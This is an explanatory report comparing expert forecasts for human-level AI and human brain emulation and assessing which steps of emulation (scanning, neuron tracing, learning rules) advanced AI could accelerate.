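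In some ways LEAP's version of AGI should be easier to build than HLMI. It needs no body, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and it can cost more than a human worker. Yet the panel's date is later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI. The definitions don't explain the later date, so much of the difference must come from who answered and how the organisers asked.

### Forecasts of around 2030

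People who follow AI forecasting closely tend to give earlier dates. AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, invited its readers and others to predict how AI would progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the respondents' median date for HLMI as 2030. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent.

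The AI Futures Project describes HLMI here as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. But Epoch AI, which analysed the same survey, gives a definition almost identical to AI Impacts' that covers "every task", not just cognitive ones. Under that definition, robots would also have to outperform plumbers and nurses by 2030.

Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Three quarters of all forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who expect powerful AI soon, and worry about it, are more likely to read such a newsletter and fill in its survey. The result therefore reflects one community's views and is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general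 think.

The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 is useful to compare with the AI Digest forecasts, which were made at around the same time. If Epoch AI reports the wording accurately, the two groups answered nearly the same question, but their dates were twelve years apart. The organisers combined the answers in different ways, but most of the gap probably comes from who took part.

Many respondents to a small survey from October 2026 also expected AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already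 exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. About two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would by 2031. But 52.4% of all respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those two thirds must expect one by then or think it has already happened.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years. That would be 2028 or 2029, close to Kurzweil's date. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

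According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030. The latest year in his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months.

It isn't clear that Hassabis has kept the same definition. Marcus (2026) quotes a longer version that Hassabis gave at Davos in January 2026 in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Under that version, an AGI would have to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and it would also need the physical abilities of elite athletes. Even proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be enough, because Hassabis said that making a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts this definition and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade. If Hassabis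 still includes physical ability, his new date requires extraordinary progress in robotics within three years.

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, has changed his estimate much less. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated the figure in 2023, according to *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Inc. Russia reports that he raised his estimate for AGI before 2028 to 65% in November 2026, amid a run of scientific results including the Riemann proof.

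Legg's estimate is for what he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In his test, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the system would have to succeed at a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a weakness. "Full AGI" would cover everything the human mind can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

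Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, so the two men disagree more than their dates suggest. In December 2025, Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years later, so between about 2030 and 2033. Full AGI matters more for uploading because it could do original neuroscience.

### How reliable the dates are

Few of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' surveys respond. The response rate was 15% in 2023, when AI Impacts offered each participant $50, and 10% in the latest round. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited researchers overall.

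A more serious problem is that AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it is drawn from. Their staff have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and may also be inclined to believe in what they are building.

Company leaders have an incentive to predict that AGI is near, because such predictions help them attract money and staff. Hassabis has also acknowledged choosing some of his language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. These motives are good reason to be wary of the leaders' dates, but their recent record is better than that of more neutral forecasters.

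In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when the leaders said something would happen in six months, it was fairly safe to expect it in six to eighteen.

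Todd included his own mistakes. As a member of the LEAP panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success on METR's test, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, months before the end of the year.

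The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about 28 years early. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The 2042 date for HLMI comes from the same survey, so its respondents had badly misjudged at least one kind of progress.

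Some forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their *AI 2027* scenario. A preliminary update had raised this to 75% by July 2026. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

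These results test forecasts of scores and sales, but nobody can yet grade forecasts of human-level AI this way. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Success on short-term questions is a poor substitute for these. The AI Digest forecasters were about right on most of the tests for 2025, and the AI Futures Project says that a naive reading of this suggests HLMI is on track for 2030. But Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 had done just as well, so the results don't favour 2030 over a later date.

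A forecaster can also understand what drives progress and still get the date wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using several comparisons, including one with the computing capacity of the brain. She then used the growth in available computation, with an allowance for better algorithms, to estimate that there would be enough around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with predicting that computation would drive the AI boom, but considers her date about twenty years too late. It bases that judgement on newer forecasts, not on the arrival of AGI.

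AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the tests imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the tests' bias towards tasks that are easy to mark. HLMI and LEAP's version of AGI both require AI to do real jobs, so Todd's evidence from test scores brings their dates forward less than it might seem to. His revenue figures are harder to dismiss, because customers are paying for AI that they find useful.

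Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat the methods as independent, and so take their agreement as stronger evidence than any one method gives. But the people behind these methods all follow the same news, so the methods aren't fully independent.

AI Impacts' date for HLMI has moved closer in every round, and someone who expects to give an earlier date next year already has a reason to give an earlier one now. Researchers also gave the latest date before AI had solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems. If asked again today, they would probably choose a date earlier than 2042, though Naam's evidence from real work is a reason not to bring the date forward as fast as test scores have risen.

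## When experts expect uploads, and in what order

Researchers have surveyed opinion on human-level AI many times, but only a few forecasts cover uploading. Most of these are about the first emulation of a human brain, which might not be a copy of a particular person. Their central dates run from the late 2040s to 2125.

### What neuroscientists expect

The latest date comes from neuroscientists. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025, *PLOS One*) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. The researchers recruited 33 through publications on how brains store memories and the other 279 through a conference on computational neuroscience. For each of three species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member. The table gives the median answers.

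| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for a human emulation is less precise than it looks because respondents had to pick the closest year from a list. The list went up in ten-year steps to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200, and ended with "never". Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 or 2135 would have picked 2125 in either case.

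The definition also required an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from that of the biological brain it was based on. Taken literally, that means a personal emulation rather than a generic one. But some respondents commented that the word "emulation" was ambiguous, so respondents may have interpreted it differently.

The 2125 answer is hard to use because the question, as quoted in the paper, doesn't say what to assume about AI. One respondent could have imagined a century of ordinary laboratory work, while another imagined AI systems taking over the research in the 2040s. If most respondents were thinking of human scientists working alone, 2125 is an estimate of when uploading would arrive without AI, and the hundred-year wait gives some support to the practical reading. If they expected AI to help, 2125 implies that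 even very capable AI would need many decades.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether a preserved brain would hold enough information for an emulation in theory. Respondents imagined an animal's brain that had been perfectly preserved and structurally mapped, with activity recordings only from other members of the species. Their median estimate of the chance that an emulation could reproduce the animal's long-term memory was 40%. It rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells. The 40% figure is more relevant to someone who dies before anyone can make such recordings, and it is generous because real preservation is rarely perfect.

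Respondents disagreed strongly, which these medians don't show. When asked a related question, how likely a preserved brain was to retain enough information to decode at least some memories, they gave a median of 41%, but their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Specialists in memory storage gave a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), though the difference could be due to chance. Only about one in ten respondents thought a human emulation had less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

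The response rates were low, at 12% for the memory researchers and 7% for the conference group, and about a quarter of those who started the survey didn't finish it. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people took part because they already cared about uploading. In a preprint of the paper, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose a grant from CryoDAO, an association that funds cryopreservation research. Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death, and McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains. These interests call for some caution about the questions on preserved brains. They matter less for the dates, because anyone selling preservation would presumably prefer a date earlier than 2125.

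### Sandberg's simulation

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, tried to calculate a date. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made 100,000 imaginary histories by drawing the uncertain quantities at random, and then counted how many had produced an emulation by each year. Each history went through the following steps:

1. The program drew the level of detail that an emulation needs, usually close to level 5 on the roadmap's scale, and worked out the computing power required.
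2. It drew a budget for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It drew a future path for the price of computing, which gave the year when that budget would buy enough power.
4. It drew a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning whole brains would begin. Scanning then took about ten years on average, and the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model varied much more widely.
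5. The emulation arrived when the computer, the scanner and the neuroscience were all ready.

Suppose that in one history the scanner arrived in 2041, a powerful enough computer in 2048 and the neuroscience in 2057. The emulation would arrive in 2057, even if the computer came ten years earlier.

Half of the histories that led to an emulation did so by 2064. The middle half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Sandberg's median of 2064 leaves out the 20% of all histories in which computers never became powerful enough. Counting those as "never" moves the median to the early 2070s.

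The computer arrived last in 56% of cases, so the date depends heavily on the forecast of computing prices. *Computing cost floor soon*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objected to an early version of the model because it made the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. That version's median date for emulation was 2059. Sandberg later tried a price curve with no floor. Even without the floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because the new curve followed the slow long-term trend in prices instead of the faster one since 2000.

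Changing one input can therefore move the answer by half a century. Sandberg described the model as largely a way of combining his own guesses. It is still useful for showing how those guesses interact, but 2064 shouldn't be treated as a measurement. The model doesn't include AI systems doing the research, so it doesn't show how human-level AI would change the date.

### Schons's late 2040s and the 2023 workshop

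Schons gives the earliest of the main dates, based on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

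Schons calls these figures optimistic. His error bars allow another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 years for the human, at up to ten times the cost. The first human emulation could therefore slip to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. All the uncertainty he mentions would make the date later, so the late 2040s are closer to the start of his range than to the middle. He has already allowed for AI, which he expects to speed up some steps much more than others. He is also forecasting a generic emulation, so he and the neuroscientists disagree less about the science than their dates suggest.

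If he is right, somebody will have emulated a fly or a fish by about 2034. The median neuroscientist gave the worm only about a 10% chance of being emulated by then. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, since Schons points out that a worm can be harder to study than a larger animal. It twists so much that researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. But his date for human emulation assumes success with a small brain first, so failure to emulate one would count against that date long before the 2040s.

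Some enthusiasts have hoped emulation would come much sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a two-day meeting near Oxford, to which the organisers invited thirty researchers. Like the institute's 2024 workshop, it was held in the hope that speeding up emulation would make AI safer, which would work only if AGI wasn't about to arrive. In an informal survey, participants differed on the chances of AGI within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years but tended to think an early date was plausible. The report doesn't include the figures, and the group didn't agree on a date for emulation.

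Robert McIntyre of Nectome, the brain preservation company, discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years, by 2028. He thought a team could scan every synapse in a year for less than $100 million. Schons extrapolates from the cost of mapping a mouse brain and estimates that the first complete map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times McIntyre's figure. With less than two years left and no mouse emulation yet, McIntyre's date looks far too early. Another team at the workshop expected to need 50 years to build a model that included the brain's other cells as well as its neurons.

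### A survey about digital minds and AGI

None of these forecasts covers whether emulation or AI will arrive first. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked a closer question in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, mostly researchers on AI or digital minds, philosophers and other academics, along with seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only systems that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical person. By AGI they meant AI that can do nearly every task of economic value at least as well as people can.

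The median participant gave a 27.5% chance that the first digital minds would come before AGI. Many answers were at or near zero, and another group clustered around 50%.

The other 72.5% includes both futures in which AGI comes first and digital minds follow, and futures with no digital minds at all. The median estimate of the chance that anyone would ever create a digital mind was 73%. Subtracting 27.5 from 73 leaves roughly 45% for AGI first and digital minds later. If digital minds ever appear, the chance that they precede AGI is about 38%. These figures are approximate, because medians from two different questions may not be consistent with each other, and at least one participant wasn't sure whether to assume that digital minds would exist.

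Participants who expected AGI before digital minds argued that companies have more reason to build a capable machine than a conscious one, and that most paid work may not require conscious experience. Some thought digital minds would be difficult to create even deliberately, and that AGI would make it much easier. Others expected AGI soon and had little idea when digital minds would arrive. Caviola and Saad warn that this uncertainty may explain part of the result, so the survey is weak evidence that digital minds have to wait for AGI.

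On the other side, some participants argued that a digital mind could be less capable than an AGI. For example, it wouldn't need a robot body, which some valuable jobs require. Another argument was that general intelligence depends on emotions, which require experience, so conscious systems would appear on the way to AGI. A few thought that existing AI systems might already be conscious. Caviola and Saad observe that most of these are reasons why digital minds could come first, but only weak reasons to think they will.

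They also asked which kinds of system could be conscious in principle, and which kind would be the first digital mind. The table gives the median answers.

| Type of system | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| AI system based on machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
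| No digital mind, ever | | 20% |

The last column adds up to 95% because each figure is a separate median. Participants were most confident that a brain simulation could be conscious, but thought an AI system was more than three times as likely to come first. They pointed out that companies are spending heavily on machine learning, while large brain simulation projects have fallen short of their goals. One said that emulations would come first only if progress in machine learning stalled.

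Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously. The AI research and policy experts gave a median 50% chance of a digital mind by 2040, while the forecasters, of whom there were only seven, gave 15%.

### Why a digital mind isn't the same as an upload

The 27.5% is not the chance that uploading comes before AGI. *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025), the questionnaire for the survey, included a check that participants understood the definition of a digital mind. A human brain emulation that could experience what people experience counted as one, but the ability to do virtually every economically useful task was not enough to qualify an AI.

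A conscious chatbot or a conscious generic emulation would therefore be a digital mind even though nobody had been uploaded. Conversely, if Piccinini is right that digital simulations probably wouldn't be conscious, a perfect copy of someone's memories and character might not be a digital mind.

The same participants would presumably give uploading before AGI a much lower chance than 27.5%. They gave a brain simulation a 15% chance of being the first digital mind, whether before or after AGI, and that category includes generic emulations and simulations of animal brains.

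### Putting the dates side by side

Metaculus has a question on the date of emulation and another on the order. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The site doesn't plan to settle that question until 2300, so most forecasters will never learn how accurate they were.

| Who made the forecast | When | What they were forecasting | Central date |
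|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Schons | 2026 | A generic human emulation, on optimistic assumptions | Late 2040s |
| Participants surveyed by Caviola and Saad | February to March 2025 | A digital mind of any kind | 2050 |
| Sandberg | 2014 | A human emulation, if one ever arrives | 2064 |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | October 2025 | A full human emulation | 2073 |
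| Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | August to October 2024 | A human emulation that behaves just like the original | 2125 |

On these dates, human-level AI comes before emulation in every forecast. The gap is only a few years with Schons's optimistic date and 83 years with the neuroscientists' date. But the order depends on how one defines human-level AI. If it means full automation of labor, which the same AI researchers put at 2098, every emulation date in the table except the neuroscientists' would come first.

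### Why the dates don't give the odds of an order

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, two medians wouldn't show how likely one event is to come before the other. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2035, 2045 or 2095, and emulation in 2055, 2065 or 2105. The median dates are 2045 and 2065.

If early AI always goes with early emulation, and late AI with late emulation, there are three possible futures, with AI arriving in 2035, 2045 or 2095 and emulation in 2055, 2065 or 2105, respectively. AI comes first in all three. If the two dates are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and emulation comes first in two of them (AI in 2095 with emulation in 2055 or 2065), a 22% chance. The median dates are the same in both cases.

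The dates for human-level AI and emulation are probably connected. If AI speeds up neuroscience, early AI makes early emulation more likely, which favours AI coming first. If AI stalls for decades while brain research continues, emulation could come first. Neither survey measured this connection, because the AI researchers weren't asked about emulation and the neuroscientists, in the published results, gave no dates for AI.

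Another problem is that the two dates come from different groups, so perhaps nobody in either group expects the 83-year gap between them. A neuroscientist who expects emulation in 2125 might expect human-level AI in 2150, and an AI researcher who expects HLMI in 2042 might expect uploads three years later.

It is better to ask the same people directly about the order, as Metaculus does in *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?*. In 2025, more than 400 forecasters put the chance at about 1%. The question counts an emulation as one route to human-level intelligence, which avoids the problem with the wording of the original claim. Hanson, by contrast, thought emulation was a bit more likely than language models to get there first. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, everyone who has thought about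 the question seems to expect AGI first. Hanson is an obvious exception, but the memo is right about the majority view.

Forecasters are much less sure that uploading would follow AGI quickly. will_aldred (2024), a Metaculus user, asked whether anyone would have uploaded a human mind by five years after AGI, and in November 2025 the forecast was 1%. Amodei also expects a longer delay. The memo's estimate of as little as about a year assumes superintelligent AI and a project costing around $10 billion, and a world that had only just reached AGI might have neither.

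## Which steps of brain emulation advanced AI could speed up

How soon uploads could follow human-level AI depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for brain tissue to soak in chemicals. Emulating a brain involves scanning it, tracing its neurons, learning how they change and running the model. These steps hold researchers up for different reasons, so AI would help with some much more than others. Nobody has yet completed all of them for any animal.

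### What the animal models can do

The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues and on *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Schons. The third column gives the largest share of an animal's neurons that anyone has recorded individually at the same time.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring map | What models reproduce | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About 50% | Complete, from about ten worms | Zigzag crawling, simple responses to the senses | Learning and most other behaviour |
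| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, checking still under way in 2025 | Swimming in response to moving scenery | Most other behaviour, such as hunting |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | About 1% | Complete | Activity in the circuits for feeding and grooming | Flight, courtship and learning |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 to 2% | About 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the cortex | The rest of the brain, and a body |

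The worm ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, and critics often ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. Modellers have enough computing power, since Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, but they are short of measurements. Researchers have recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of a cell, so the builders of the OpenWorm model had to borrow values from other species.

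The worm's wiring diagram also doesn't show some of the signals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that nobody would have predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

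Wiring alone can still explain a good deal. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a very simple model of nearly every neuron in a fly's brain. When they stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. But they had silenced most of the model to prevent interference. For mice, modellers have managed only pieces of the brain. One example from the Allen Institute is a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

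Zanichelli and colleagues require much more than this of even a minimal emulation. Such an emulation needs a complete and verified wiring map, many cell types, several compartments within each neuron, interacting chemical systems, and connections that grow and disappear with experience. No model of any animal meets all of these conditions.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed an image of a brain lighting up beside a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a much smaller claim.

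Eon, where Shiu is now head of engineering, connected his brain model to a virtual fly body that another group had built. When the fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body (a real fly has more than 1,000) and turns their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate a fly carry out the movement. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. They describe the model's visual activity as "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does, and say that learning is largely missing.

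In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon's fly has none of these, and that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The video therefore can't show whether the brain model contributes anything.

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, gave a virtual fly the nervous system of a worm, and her team trained this combination to walk too, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A review of *The digital sphinx* in the journal *eLife* says that the team trained the software linking the worm's neurons to the fly's legs, whereas Eon relied on links chosen by hand and on controllers that could already walk. Despite this difference, the result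 shows that a walking fly body is very weak evidence of a fly's brain. A more direct test would put a randomly wired brain into Eon's set-up. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that such a fly might also walk.

Shiu largely agreed, telling The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser, as saying he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes the stricter test of whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. An upload would also have to carry one particular fly's memories. Eon's demonstration was useful engineering, but it combined published models and didn't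 provide any of the measurements that modellers lack.

### Scanning is mostly physical work

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200,000 cubic millimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to scan a human brain. The AI model Claude helped a lot with the calculation.

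The memo's cheapest option is expansion microscopy. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells to 16 to 24 times its original width, after which an ordinary light microscope can make out synapses. The sum then goes as follows:

1. One microscope has imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours. If it ran all year, it would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres.
2. At that speed, a human brain would take 1,200,000 ÷ 1.3, or roughly 900,000 microscope-years.
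3. Another type of microscope collects image data 56 times as fast, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

So 16,000 of the faster microscopes could scan a brain in a year, and would cost about $4 billion at today's prices. The last step in this calculation is the weakest, because the faster microscopes don't yet produce images sharp enough to trace every neuron. If engineers couldn't sharpen the images without losing the extra speed, 16,000 microscopes would need 56 years. The memo's figure of about 190,000 microscope-years for electron microscopes is also less reliable than it looks. The memo describes the scan of a whole mouse brain as already done, but Schons gives similar numbers as a projection, and the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is one cubic millimetre.

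The plan also requires cutting the brain into 1.2 million cubes and soaking each one in gels and stains for four to five days. Robots could do the handling, which takes about an hour and a half per cube, but they couldn't shorten the soaking. Software would then have to join the images of the cubes. A ten-centimetre axon (the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals) would cross about 100 cuts. If the software matched the two ends at each cut with 99% accuracy, it would follow the whole axon only about 37% of the time. The memo gives no estimate of how hard this joining would be.

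AI could help by designing better microscopes, since a faster design can save more time than adding thousands of machines. But people are already improving microscope designs without human-level AI. According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably couldn't scan a living brain in enough detail to make slicing unnecessary, because no known signal could carry that much information out without damaging the tissue.

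### Tracing neurons may need only narrow AI

Software already does most of the work of tracing neurons, but people have to check it because it sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that correcting the first complete map of a fly's brain took 33 person-years.

Even the estimate of 300 billion hours for a human brain (86 billion neurons at three and a half hours each) may be too low. It is based on the speed of experts who, Zanichelli and colleagues report, had fully corrected only 104 neurons, and a sample that small cuts off any fibre that leaves it. Schons says that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the neurons in a human brain would take 3.4 trillion hours.

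*Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, introduces a Google system designed to reduce this labour. PATHFINDER traces short fragments of neurons, finds possible ways to join them, and scores how plausible each resulting shape is. The scoring network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it can reject a join whose branches or proportions look wrong. Schons estimates that the system reduces human checking about 80-fold.

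This greatly reduces the cost of mapping a mouse brain. In December 2024, before PATHFINDER, E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping tools, estimated that checking would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95% of the total for a mouse connectome. Dividing that by 80 leaves roughly $90 million to $260 million, about as much as the imaging.

An 80-fold saving isn't nearly enough for a human brain. It would cut the work from 300 billion hours to 3.8 billion, or 1.9 million person-years of 2,000 hours each. Another estimate comes from Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*. They trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which reduced its errors by 4.4%, and calculated that this would save 157 person-years of checking on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, checking a mouse brain would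 have taken about 157 ÷ 0.044, or 3,600 person-years, before the improvement. A human brain, at 2,400 times the volume, would take about 8.6 million. For 1,000 people to finish in five years, better software would have to reduce the work by a further factor of 400 to 1,700.

That software wouldn't have to be anything like a human-level AI. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on decisions that human checkers make, such as whether two fragments belong to one neuron. Guessing would score 50%. On mouse and fly tissue, three small networks that can do only this task scored 74% to 95% after training on a few thousand examples of each decision. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are general-purpose models, scored 62% to 76% after seeing four examples.

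General training did help with unfamiliar tissue. Li and colleagues tested the systems on human brain samples, which none of them had trained on. The best small network spotted wrongly merged neurons with 67% accuracy, while Gemma 4 12B, a general-purpose model trained on the same mouse and fly examples, reached 77%. But Gemma is far from the most capable AI available, and training on human tissue might close the gap. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 716,000 expert decisions from four species, including humans.

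Even 95% accuracy is too low for correcting a map of the human brain. People made about three million corrections to the fly map, or roughly 20 per neuron. If human neurons needed only that many and software got 95% of them right, each neuron would still have one mistake on average. However, the task is well defined and can be scored, and the supply of examples is growing. Narrow AI has usually improved fast under these conditions. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a system on earlier human corrections, and the system did the equivalent of four person-years of checking on a fly.

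Chemistry might also make tracing neurons easier. E11 Bio (2025) notes that tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons took years and more than a million manual fixes. It is developing protein "barcodes" that would give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that software could recognise the same cell on both sides of a gap. But living neurons have to make these proteins, which is easier to arrange in a mouse than in a person.

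### Learning how neurons change needs data

A wiring map doesn't show the rules by which experience strengthens, weakens or removes a synapse. Most models leave these rules out and keep the connections fixed. According to the memo, a human emulation of this type would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

The main reason a frozen emulation would fall short of an upload is that it couldn't learn. It might recognise a friend and start a conversation, but it wouldn't remember the meeting. People with severe amnesia are still people, so someone might be willing to be uploaded in that condition. But amnesia usually leaves a person able to pick up new habits and skills, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

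If the rules were only nearly right, an emulation might start out as the right person and gradually become someone else. Small chemical changes can greatly affect how people learn and feel, whereas people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, some antidepressants alter emotional responses, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of what someone learned that day.

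Researchers can't easily observe the rules at work, because the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue and so provide only a single snapshot. Recording living neurons is also difficult, and Schons says in his guide that whole-brain recordings of mice may not arrive until late this century, if ever.

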